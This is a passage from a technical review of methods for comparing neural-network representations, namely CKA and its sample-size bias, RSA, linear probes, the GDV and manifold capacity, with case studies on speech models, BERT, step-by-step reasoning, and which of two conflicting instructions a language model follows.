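CKA replaces distances with inner products. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of *n* items and one column for each feature, and subtract each column's mean. The table K = XXᵀ then holds the inner product of every pair of rows. Let L = YYᵀ be the same table for a second representation Y. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all *i* and *j*, including *i* = *j*. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The numerator also equals the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, so it is large when many features of X vary together with features of Y.

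Rotating or reflecting all the vectors leaves their inner products unchanged, so it doesn't affect CKA. Multiplying every vector by the same number has no effect either, because the factor cancels. But stretching a representation along only one direction changes the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) explain in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers adopted CKA because Kornblith and colleagues (2019) had found that it could match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random seeds, which several older scores could not do.

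Diedrichsen and colleagues show that RSA is identical to linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, measures agreement by the cosine instead of the correlation, and corrects for pairs that share an item. Their proof assumes that the noise is independent and equally large for every item.

The labels can also serve as Y, written as a single column of +1s and −1s. In example (a), the CKA between the vectors and the labels is 0.01, because the second coordinate accounts for almost all of the inner products. Dividing that coordinate by ten raises CKA to 0.71, though a linear probe is perfect both before and after the change. In example (b), where the label is the sign of the product of the two coordinates, linear CKA is exactly 0.

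### The readouts and tasks behind CKA

CKA trains no probe, but it is mathematically equivalent to comparing a certain kind of linear readout over a certain set of tasks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive this as follows:

1. Give each of the *n* items a target value, and collect the values in a list **z**. Choose the weights **w** that maximise (1/*n*) **z**ᵀX**w** − ½ **w**ᵀG**w**. The first term rewards outputs that line up with the targets, and the matrix G sets the penalty on the weights.
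2. The best weights are **w** = (1/*n*) G⁻¹Xᵀ**z**. The readout's outputs are therefore A**z**, where A = (1/*n*) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. The same calculation for Y gives outputs B**z**.
3. The agreement between the two readouts is the inner product of their outputs, **z**ᵀAB**z**.
4. Average over random targets that have equal variance and no correlation between items. The terms that combine two different items' targets average to zero, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of AB.

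If G is a constant times the identity matrix, A is proportional to K and B to L. Dividing the average agreement between the readouts by the geometric mean of each readout's average agreement with itself then gives exactly linear CKA. Other penalties lead to other established scores:

| Penalty matrix G | Implied readout | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| constant × identity | each weight proportional to its feature's covariance with the target | linear CKA |
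| covariance of the features | ordinary least squares | mean squared canonical correlation |
| covariance + constant × identity | ridge regression | GULP distance |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs directions in the two representations so that each pair is as correlated as possible. GULP averages the squared distance between the readouts' outputs instead of their inner product.

With two equally common labels coded as +1 and −1, the CKA weights implied by the first row point from one class average to the other, the same direction that a nearest class mean classifier uses. Unlike least squares, CKA doesn't discount directions with a large spread. In example (a), replacing CKA's penalty with the CCA penalty gives a score of 0.71 whether or not we divide the second coordinate by ten. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore partly means choosing a readout, even though the researcher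 never trains one.

The choice of tasks is stranger, because the targets are uncorrelated between items. Two almost identical sentences receive unrelated values, as they do when researchers shuffle labels for a control. Real properties such as part of speech aren't like this. Harvey and colleagues show how to use targets that vary smoothly with the input, in which case the average in step 4 includes the covariance between targets. They also suggest comparing readouts on particular targets when a researcher has a specific hypothesis. The average can hide a large disagreement on one task, but they show that the best and worst cases are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (AB + BA)/2.

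Their result covers regression, and they leave classifiers such as logistic regression to future work. It also concerns the readouts' outputs on the items used to fit them. High CKA therefore means that readouts from the two representations give similar outputs on average, but not that either readout would be accurate on new examples.

The Procrustes distance is a stricter comparison. It measures the difference that remains after rotating one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible. Harvey and colleagues prove that if this distance is small, the readouts must also be similar on average, after suitable scaling. However, the readouts can be similar even when the distance is large, if the differences between the two representations are spread over many dimensions.

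### Similar vectors and similar performance

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* connects similarity scores to a chosen family of predictors. It measures how much of each representation's variance a map from that family can reconstruct from the other representation, and uses the lower of the two figures as the score. Expanding the family can raise the score but never lower it, so two representations may look different when the family contains only rotations but nearly identical when it contains all linear maps.

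The paper examined 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. For networks without convolutions, it compared established similarity scores with how well one layer could be reconstructed from the other by rotation and overall rescaling, which do not change linear CKA. This reconstruction score explained 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA, but only 65% in SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation that first discards all but the highest-variance directions.

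The paper also tested whether networks with similar representations perform similarly. It trained a "stitching" layer to feed one network's vectors into the remaining layers of another, then measured how much of the second network's accuracy remained. Pairs that could reconstruct each other's vectors almost perfectly nearly always kept over 95% of that accuracy. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores also kept over 95%, since a network can classify images without representing every detail of them. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two encoders differ in a particular property. All the networks were trained image classifiers, and none were transformers.

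A high CKA doesn't guarantee similar probe accuracy either, unless the CKA is exactly 1. If we delete the first coordinate in example (a), the CKA between the original and shortened vectors is 0.99995, but a linear probe's accuracy drops from 100% to 50% because that coordinate carried the label.

### Why unrelated representations can score 0.89

CKA needs no labels when it compares two encoders, but its standard estimate still depends heavily on the number of examples. Suppose that X and Y are unrelated, and that each has *n* rows of *p* independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ignoring the small effect of subtracting the column means, we can calculate the expected sums in the CKA formula:

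- Each diagonal entry of K is a vector's squared length. Its average is *p*, and the average of its square is *p*² + 2*p*.
- Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent vectors. Its average is 0, and the average of its square is *p*.
- In the numerator, the off-diagonal products average to zero because K and L are unrelated. The *n* diagonal products average *p*² each, so the total is *np*².
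- In the denominator, the sum of the squared entries of K averages *n*(*p*² + 2*p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*p*, or *np*(*p* + *n* + 1). The sum for L is the same.

Dividing one by the other gives

CKA ≈ *np*² / *np*(*p* + *n* + 1) = *p* / (*p* + *n* + 1),

or about *p*/(*p* + *n*). Murphy and colleagues cite an equivalent formula that also allows the two representations to have different numbers of features. With 4,096 features and 500 examples, two unrelated representations score about 0.89. With 50,000 examples, they score about 0.08.

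The numerator comes entirely from the diagonal, where the formula compares each item with itself. In high dimensions, independent vectors are nearly at right angles, so both similarity matrices have large diagonals and small entries elsewhere, which makes them look alike even though the representations are unrelated.

Real vectors usually vary much more along some directions than others, which reduces the bias. The participation ratio, a common measure of how many directions matter, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. It ranges from 1, when one direction accounts for all the variance, to *p*, when the variance is equal along all *p* directions. For normally distributed vectors, the same derivation works approximately with the participation ratio in place of *p*.

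| Examples | CKA of unrelated vectors, participation ratio 4,096 | CKA of unrelated vectors, participation ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Two layers of the same encoder can have very different participation ratios, so a small sample may inflate their scores by different amounts and change which layer scores higher. Murphy and colleagues saw a misleading trend of this kind when they compared two image networks with brain recordings. Standard CKA rose through the layers of both networks, even after they shuffled the recordings so that responses no longer matched the images. For magnetic signals recorded from the back of the head, the shuffled and real data scored the same.

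### Removing the bias

The usual remedy sets the diagonals of K and L to zero. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the resulting tables, calculated before subtracting any means, and **1** for a column of ones, an estimator from Song and colleagues (2012) replaces the numerator of CKA with

S(X, Y) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3)).

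The first term, tr(K̃L̃), adds up the products for pairs of different items. The other two terms subtract the means without using an item twice in the same product. Debiased CKA is S(X, Y) / √(S(X, X) × S(Y, Y)). It is close to zero for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, it was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for brain scans matched to the right images. For the magnetic signals, it showed no similarity even with the right images.

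The correction matters for tests of whether one language model derives from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that these tests often use few examples and long vectors, and that researchers take a high CKA as a sign of common origin. It also reports that debiasing removed most of the apparent similarity between unrelated random representations. The correction helps with large samples too. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 examples with vectors of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. For those sizes, the formula above gives a standard CKA of up to 0.08 between unrelated representations, while shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054 with the debiased version.

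The debiased score is still biased, because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They instead study the squared distance S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y), which has an unbiased estimator. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when one representation is scaled up or down.

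Neuroscientists have another problem because they record only some of the neurons in a brain region. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is then too low. Its denominator compares each population with itself, and is inflated by the products of each neuron with itself. By the paper's formula, two populations with a true CKA of 1 and a participation ratio of 300 would score only about 0.40 if researchers recorded 200 neurons from each. The paper's estimator also leaves out these same-neuron products. For an encoder, researchers can usually record every unit, so the correction for examples is enough unless they treat the units as a sample from a larger population.

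Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the items in one representation many times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ) if the observed score *s* is above τ, and 0 otherwise. A perfect match still scores 1. For CKA, the results closely match those of the debiased estimator.

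Shuffling can also correct for a search over layers. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of layers even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, record the highest score, and repeat this to set a threshold that accounts for the search.

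They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that the representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, even between image and text models. They compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 image–text pairs. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. They conclude that the convergence in CKA largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 could still reflect a weaker trend.

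They also used mutual nearest neighbours, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Its chance level in this experiment was 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the vectors' length. The measure's correlation with model ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. The better models therefore agreed more on which items were neighbours, even though much of the apparent agreement in their overall geometry came from vector length and the number of layers.

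Even with the bias removed, estimates still vary randomly between samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined this for image models by repeatedly drawing subsets of images. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, but a version that gives weight only to very close pairs still varied slightly more with 30,000.

### When a few dimensions or items dominate

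Even with unlimited data, linear CKA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. In example (a), the second coordinate has ten times the spread of the first, and so 100 times the variance. The CKA formula squares the variances, so the second coordinate counts 10,000 times as much as the first in the denominator.

Language models often have such dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the "rogue" dimensions in all four transformers they studied, including BERT, were particularly sensitive to full stops, to the first position in the input, or to both. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. Elsewhere in the input, the averages were 0.62 and 0.56. An RSA that includes first tokens could therefore measure position instead of meaning.

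Standardising each dimension helps if the large variation lies along individual dimensions. Whitening goes further and rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. If we whiten both representations on the same items we use to calculate CKA, we get the CCA score. That score is useless when there are at least as many dimensions as items, because the least-squares readouts can fit any targets perfectly and all representations with linearly independent items score 1.

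In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) used whitening to compare transformers with Mamba, a recurrent alternative. One direction dominates the transformers' vectors, while Mamba's variance is spread much more evenly. They calculated the whitening from 10,000 tokens of general text, then measured CKA on one type of fact at a time, such as people's occupations. Whitening each type separately would have removed the differences in shape they wanted to compare. The two kinds of model were much more similar on individual types of fact than on general text.

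Part of that difference may come from sample size, because the CKA formula they give doesn't correct for it and whitening raises the participation ratio. For fully whitened, unrelated vectors with 2,048 dimensions, standard CKA would be about 0.17 with 10,000 examples but 0.67 with 1,000. Vectors for a single type of fact probably vary along fewer directions, which would make the bias smaller, and a shuffled control would measure the remaining bias. Their nearest-neighbour comparison is stronger evidence that the models are similar. They found high overlap at corresponding depths, while chance overlap was about 0.001 because they used 10,000 tokens and the ten nearest neighbours.

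Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also trained probes to check whether the transformers' dominant direction carried extra factual information. Removing the largest directions reduced probe accuracy by similar amounts in both kinds of model, so the direction that most affects unwhitened CKA was not especially important to the probes.

A few unusual items can distort the score as well. Suppose that each of 100 items has a single number, +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest. A second representation is identical except that one of the +1s becomes 100. The CKA between the two falls from 1 to 0.04, though a probe that uses the sign still classifies every item correctly. RSA's result depends on the type of correlation. Pearson's correlation between the two distance tables is 0.07, but Spearman's, which uses only the ranks of the distances, is 0.95.

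According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues showed in papers from 2022 and 2023 that shifting a subset of the vectors can change CKA substantially without altering what the network does. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) ran a similar test, altering 2% of the items by increasing amounts. CKA eventually fell almost to zero, as did two scores based on nearest neighbours. The paper proposes scores that use only the order of distances and proves that the effect of outliers on these scores depends on the share of items affected, not on how far those items move.

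## Studies that apply both methods to the same representations

If one study trains a probe and another runs RSA on a different encoder, their results may differ because of the encoders, the data or the methods. Running both methods on the same vectors rules out the first two explanations. The methods may still measure slightly different things, which explains several apparent contradictions between their results.

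### Speech sounds in trained and untrained models

*Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) compares linear probes with RSA on three models that process speech. The first is a transformer trained to transcribe speech. The second is a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with pictures, and the third is a recurrent network of nearly the same design trained to transcribe the same captions. The study also includes a copy of each model with random weights. It uses both methods to look for phonemes, which are distinct speech sounds such as the "k" in "cat".

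They ran both methods at two scales. At the scale of a single frame, which lasts a few milliseconds, the probe predicted the frame's phoneme. RSA correlated the similarity of two frames' vectors with whether the frames had the same phoneme. At the scale of a whole utterance, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi pooled the vectors of all frames into one. The probe then predicted, for each phoneme, whether it occurred anywhere in the utterance. RSA correlated the similarity of two pooled vectors with the similarity of the two phoneme sequences, defined as

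similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − edit distance(*a*, *b*) / length of the longer sequence.

The edit distance is the number of phonemes one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other.

| Scale | Method | Transformer: trained against untrained | Recurrent models: trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Probe | clear difference | little difference |
| Single frame | RSA | low scores for both | low scores for both |
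| Whole utterance | Probe | clear difference | clear difference |
| Whole utterance | RSA | clear difference | clear difference |

A researcher who used only the single-frame probe would have concluded that training hardly affects how recurrent models encode phonemes. With whole utterances, both methods showed the effect of training from the early recurrent layers onwards.

Chrupała and colleagues attribute the single-frame probe's result to how the networks mix information. An untrained recurrent network combines each frame with the frames just before it and recombines the features at every layer. This gives a linear probe some local context, much as Zhang and Bowman had found with text, and the probe's scores on the untrained recurrent networks rose with depth. An untrained transformer mixes all the frames of the utterance from the first layer, so its vectors are close to random and depth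 doesn't help.

For whole utterances, they suggest that averaging over time brings the untrained recurrent network's vectors close to zero and so makes them uninformative. Short vectors can't be the full explanation, because vector length doesn't affect cosine similarity and a linear probe can compensate with larger weights. The differences between the pooled vectors must also carry little phonemic information, or the optimiser must have failed to find large enough weights.

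The low single-frame RSA scores may be partly due to how few pairs of frames have the same phoneme, because a correlation with such an unbalanced yes-or-no variable can't easily be large. Suppose a language has 40 equally common phonemes, so that one pair in 40 matches, and matching pairs are on average one standard deviation more similar than the rest. The correlation is then only about 0.15. If half of the pairs matched, the same difference would give 0.45. Chrupała and colleagues used each frame in only one pair, which keeps the pairs independent but doesn't balance them. Drawing equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs would have made the RSA scores easier to interpret. Even then, RSA might have stayed low if the speaker's voice or the loudness accounted for most of the distance between frames.

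The two whole-utterance tests agree but measure different properties. "Cat" and "tack" contain the same three phonemes in opposite orders, so the probe's labels for them are identical. Their sequence similarity is only 0.33, because two of the three phonemes must be replaced to turn one into the other. Encoding phoneme order can therefore raise a model's RSA score but not its probe score. Chrupała and colleagues acknowledge this confound and leave it to future work. Both targets also depend on utterance length. A sequence of 10 phonemes and one of 30 can't have a similarity above 0.33, and longer utterances tend to contain more distinct phonemes. A model that encoded little more than duration would probably score above chance on both tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a model encodes phonemes than it looks.

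They did check another confound. Captions of similar pictures tend to use similar words, so the caption-matching network could have scored well on RSA by encoding the pictures' content. They predicted the sequence similarities from the similarity of the pictures alone, then measured how much the error fell when they added the similarity of the network's vectors. For the upper recurrent layers, it still fell substantially.

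They also tried replacing the plain average over frames with a weighted one, and trained the weights to maximise the RSA score or minimise the probe's error. This made the results more erratic. RSA also loses its main advantage over probes here, because it now has weights to fit.

Chrupała and colleagues regard sensitivity to training as desirable in a method. That is reasonable for a study of what training adds, but it doesn't make the single-frame probe wrong. If random recurrent layers make phonemes easier to separate, a probe should detect that. Chrupała and colleagues also recommend including untrained models in every analysis, which is sound whether the aim is to measure what training adds or how easily phonemes can be separated.

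### Weak clusters and accurate linear probes in BERT

In the speech study, the two methods disagreed mainly about single frames. *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models* (Kissane, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) reports a sharper conflict in a test of whether BERT distinguishes phrasal verbs, such as "give up", from prepositional verbs, such as "look at". Linear probes reached 99% accuracy on the vector of the main verb, while a distance-based score showed almost no separation between the two kinds of verb.

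The score was the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018) had introduced in *How deep is deep enough?* To calculate it for vectors with D dimensions:

1. Standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then halve the result.
2. Calculate the average distance between two items of the same class, and average this over the classes.
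3. Calculate the average distance between items of two different classes, and average this over all pairs of classes.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2 and divide by √D.

The GDV is about 0 if the labels are shuffled and −1 if the classes are very well separated. For two round clusters in a plane, centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1), Schilling and colleagues obtained −0.72 when each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.2 and −0.14 when the standard deviation was 1. They preferred the GDV to a probe's accuracy partly because adding a classification layer disturbs the network, though this objection doesn't apply to probes on a frozen encoder.

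BERT's strongest GDV for the main verb was −0.049, at layer 3. Kissane, Schilling and Krauss take the GDV as a measure of linear separability, so they infer that BERT may encode the distinction non-linearly, and that the probes could detect it because they aren't limited to linear structure. But both probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, were linear. A linear probe can't reach 99% on new examples unless a flat boundary separates nearly all of them. The probe results therefore rule out this explanation for the weak GDV, at least for the verbs they tested. Evidence for non-linear encoding would require a non-linear probe that clearly outperformed the linear ones.

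The four-point examples from the first section confirm that the GDV doesn't measure linear separability. With many copies of each point, example (a), where a flat boundary separates the labels perfectly, has a GDV of −0.50. Example (b), where opposite corners of a square share a label and no flat boundary can separate the labels, has a GDV of −0.21, about four times as strong as BERT's best value.

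The low GDV has a simpler explanation, which we can derive for two equally common classes in many dimensions. Let *r* be the share of a dimension's variance that the label explains, averaged over all dimensions. After step 1, every dimension has a variance of 1/4. Two items from the same class then have an average squared difference of (1 − *r*)/2 per dimension. For items from different classes, the gap between the class averages raises this to (1 + *r*)/2. In high dimensions, most distances lie close to the square root of the average squared distance, so

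GDV ≈ √((1 − *r*)/2) − √((1 + *r*)/2).

A linear probe can reach high accuracy even when the GDV shows weak separation. A GDV of −0.049 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.07, the value we would get if 53 of BERT's 768 dimensions matched the label perfectly and the other 715 were unrelated to it. If only one dimension matched the label, the GDV would be −0.0009, but a linear probe could still classify every item using that dimension alone. If the label instead explained 7% of the variance in every dimension, and the remaining variation were independent and normally distributed, 73 dimensions would be enough for 99% accuracy.

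Schilling and colleagues describe the GDV as independent of dimensionality, but they showed this by repeating existing coordinates, which keeps the proportion of informative coordinates roughly the same. Adding unrelated dimensions lowers *r* and weakens the GDV.

The GDV also does not reflect how correlations between features can help classification, because it adds up squared differences one dimension at a time. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Classification at the accuracy limit*, tested classifiers on artificial data with adjustable correlations. The GDV grew steadily stronger as they moved the class centres apart. When the features within each class were strongly correlated, classifiers that could use the correlations did better than naive Bayes, which treats features as independent.

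In the BERT study, the two methods also disagreed about which layers separated the classes best. The GDV was most negative, indicating the best separation, at layers 3 and 4. Logistic regression scored about 0.80 to 0.84 at those layers, below its 0.87 at the input layer, and its accuracy peaked at layer 6. Across layers, the rank correlation between the GDV and logistic regression's accuracy on the main verb was 0.32 (p = 0.285), whereas we would expect a negative correlation if the methods agreed.

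The probe scores are also limited as evidence because the test set's 1,145 sentences contain only nine multi-word verbs. Kissane and colleagues kept these verbs out of training, but three of them ("take up", "look after" and "get over") share their main verb with training examples such as "take over", "look at" and "get into". At the input layer, where the vector doesn't yet reflect the rest of the sentence, logistic regression scored 0.87 and the other linear probe 0.63. A probe that misclassified every sentence with "depend on" and got all the others right would score exactly 0.87, so a single verb may account for a difference of several points between layers. An accuracy of 0.99 is more reliable, because a probe must do well on all nine verbs to reach it.

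The same combination of results does not have to lead to a claim of non-linear encoding. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) compared four sentence patterns, including "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top", using 800 sentences from fiction. The strongest GDV was only about −0.07, but a linear probe distinguished the patterns after layer 2. Liu and Wu conclude that the patterns are linearly decodable, which a linear probe can establish.

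### Separability during step-by-step reasoning

The GDV depends on average distances, so it can't be used to determine whether a flat boundary exists. Manifold capacity is a distance-based alternative. In this literature, a manifold is the set of vectors that share a label, and manifold capacity measures how many dimensions a linear readout needs to separate such sets with a flat boundary. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) introduced the theory.

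Suppose that we project all the vectors onto a randomly chosen subspace and check whether a flat boundary still separates the labels. In a subspace with very few dimensions, it usually won't. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) defines the critical dimension, N\*, as the smallest number of dimensions for which the probability of separation is at least one half. The capacity is the number of classes divided by N\*, so for two classes it is

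capacity = 2 / N\*.

High capacity means that a few random dimensions are enough.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate N\* without running all these projections. They reverse the sign of every vector in one class. A flat boundary through the origin separates the original classes only if all the resulting vectors lie on the same side of it. The sums of these vectors with non-negative weights form a cone. N\* is the average squared length of a standard normal random vector after projection onto the nearest point of the cone, and it is small when the cone is narrow.

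In example (a), the cone is almost a half-plane because the second coordinate is so large. N\* is 1.44, which gives a capacity of 1.39. Dividing the second coordinate by ten narrows the cone to a right angle and raises the capacity to 2, although a linear probe is perfect both before and after the change. In example (b), the cone fills the whole plane, N\* is 2 and the capacity is 1. Capacity therefore depends on linear separability but also, like other distance-based scores, on how large the variation along the label's direction is relative to the rest of the variation.

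Chun, Polo and Chung tracked capacity while Ministral 3 8B Reasoning worked through 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations. The model solved the operations one at a time in a fixed written format, so the researchers could collect vectors at the same point in all 256 solutions, such as just before the model wrote the result of operation 11. To measure the capacity for an operation, they grouped the vectors by the true answer to that operation. The model got 99% of the final answers right with the written steps and 59% without them.

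An operation's capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, less steeply, when a later operation required the result. The accuracy of linear probes on the same vectors also peaked at the moment of computation, but it stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations. The same capacity pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task where Ministral determined from descriptions whether applicants met criteria such as a minimum income.

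To interpret a capacity, we need to know what capacity random labels would give. By Cover's count, a flat boundary through the origin can separate half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives this limit as a capacity of 2 for a linear readout. Separating *n* randomly labelled points therefore takes about *n*/2 dimensions. For 256 items, N\* is about 128 and the capacity is 2/128, or about 0.016. The model's vectors varied mainly along about ten directions, but this doesn't change the benchmark, because Cover's count requires only that the points be in general position.

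The benchmark changes with the number of items, so capacities from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable. With 1,024 randomly labelled points, N\* would be about 512 and the capacity 0.004. Chun and colleagues used 256 items throughout, so their comparisons over time don't have this problem.

They interpret the findings to mean that the model keeps an old result in a form that a trained probe can recover, but arranges its vectors for easy linear readout only when it needs that result. This is plausible, but several features of the two scores would make capacity fall faster than accuracy even if the model just encoded the result less strongly over time.

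Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, it can change little even when the distance between classes changes a lot. If two normally distributed classes are six standard deviations apart, the best linear boundary classifies 99.9% of items correctly, and halving the distance lowers this only to 93.3%. Training can also align a probe with the direction that best separates the classes, whereas a random subspace captures only part of that direction.

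Capacity is also more sensitive to exceptions than probe accuracy, because it requires a boundary that separates all 256 items without error. The labels came from the true answers, so a few solutions in which the model reached the wrong answer could lower capacity considerably, much as a few odd examples changed DirectProbe's cluster counts. The model gpt-oss-20b got every operation right in only 170 of its 256 solutions. Ministral did so in 251, so errors are unlikely to explain its results.

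Chun and colleagues suggest that the model rotates old results out of the subspace it computes in. Rotating all the vectors together can't lower their capacity, since N\* depends only on the shape of the cone. So either the separation between the classes must have shrunk relative to the other variation, or the classes must have become more irregular in shape.

Their evidence that capacity reflects computation is stronger. In one variant, they had the model leave out the earlier results when it wrote the step that combined them. The capacity of those results still rose at that step, so the rise doesn't just reflect that the model was about to write them. Capacity also correlated at 0.72 with how strongly the model attended to the results it was combining. Nobody changed the vectors to test whether low capacity prevents the model from using a result, so treating capacity as readiness remains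 an interpretation.

Unlike a probe, capacity has no training settings to choose, which is an advantage. But it is computed without held-out items, so it describes only the 256 vectors at hand and can't show whether a boundary would work on new ones.

### Two distance rules that lead to different conclusions

Unlike the procedures described so far, the one used in a study of conflicting instructions is both a trained probe and a distance-based score. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. One instruction in each pair was in the system prompt, which a developer writes, and the other was in the user's message. For example, the system prompt might ask for JSON, a structured data format, and the user for plain prose. The researchers tried to tell from a model's vectors which instruction it followed.

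One study compared three linear readouts of Llama-3.1-8B's vector at the last token of the prompt. Let **μ**₊ be the average vector when the model follows the system prompt, **μ**₋ the average when it follows the user, and **Σ** the within-class covariance.

- The mean-difference readout uses the direction **μ**₊ − **μ**₋ and puts its threshold halfway between the projected averages.
- The covariance-corrected readout uses the direction **Σ**⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋), with a tiny constant added for numerical stability.
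- Logistic regression learns its direction by minimising its loss, with a penalty on large weights.

The mean-difference readout is the nearest-class-mean rule from the first section. To see this, subtract the squared distance to **μ**₊ from the squared distance to **μ**₋. The terms in ‖**x**‖² cancel, which leaves

‖**x** − **μ**₋‖² − ‖**x** − **μ**₊‖² = 2(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)ᵀ(**x** − **m**),

where **m** is the midpoint between the two averages. The left side is positive when **x** is closer to **μ**₊, and the right side is positive when **x** projects beyond the midpoint, so the two rules always give the same label.

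The covariance-corrected readout also assigns each item to the nearest class average when its threshold is at the midpoint, but it uses the Mahalanobis distance. This distance gives less weight to directions along which members of the same class vary a lot. The squared distance from **x** to **μ** is (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**), and the same subtraction gives 2(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **m**).

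The next table compares the readouts' best scores with those of a classifier whose only inputs were which pair of instructions the prompt contained, how each was worded and which one was in the system prompt. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5. For the other two models, the best covariance-corrected scores came from generated tokens, the last one for Qwen2.5-7B and the first one for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen2.5-7B had already written its response by the last token, so its score of 0.95 doesn't show that the outcome could be predicted from its vectors in advance.

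| Model | Prompt details only | Mean difference | Covariance-corrected | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

A researcher who measured plain distance to the class averages would conclude that the vectors contain almost no information beyond the details of the prompt. Correcting the distance for covariance, with the same class averages, reverses that conclusion and scores higher than logistic regression. The choice of distance therefore mattered more here than whether the researchers trained a classifier by minimising a loss. Logistic regression could have represented the better boundary, so its lower score must come from its penalty, its optimisation or the limited sample.

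The correction can help so much because it can cancel noise that coordinates share. Suppose one coordinate is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise, and another is the same noise without the label. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the mean-difference readout ignores the second, and its accuracy is 81% if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.14. The covariance-corrected readout subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers the label perfectly. Linear CKA implicitly uses the mean-difference direction when it compares vectors with two equally common labels, so it would miss this structure too.

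The correction requires estimating **Σ**, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for vectors with 4,096 dimensions, but the Llama analysis used 5,000 examples. That makes overfitting a concern, but the readouts scored between 0.494 and 0.498 with shuffled labels, so the high scores can't come from testing them on their own training examples.

The comparison with prompt details is less secure because the classifier that used them, a logistic regression, added a separate contribution from each detail. Suppose the model always follows an instruction to write prose over one to write JSON, and English over Spanish, wherever the instructions appear. Whether it follows the system prompt then depends on the combination of instruction pair and order. A sum of separate contributions can't represent such combinations, just as logistic regression fails on example (b). A classifier with a separate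 term for each combination might score well above 0.80, which would reduce the 17-point advantage of the covariance-corrected readout.

When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained the covariance-corrected readout on one category of instruction conflict and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. The readout may therefore have learned which instruction wins in many specific conflicts, instead of a general signal of whose instruction the model follows.

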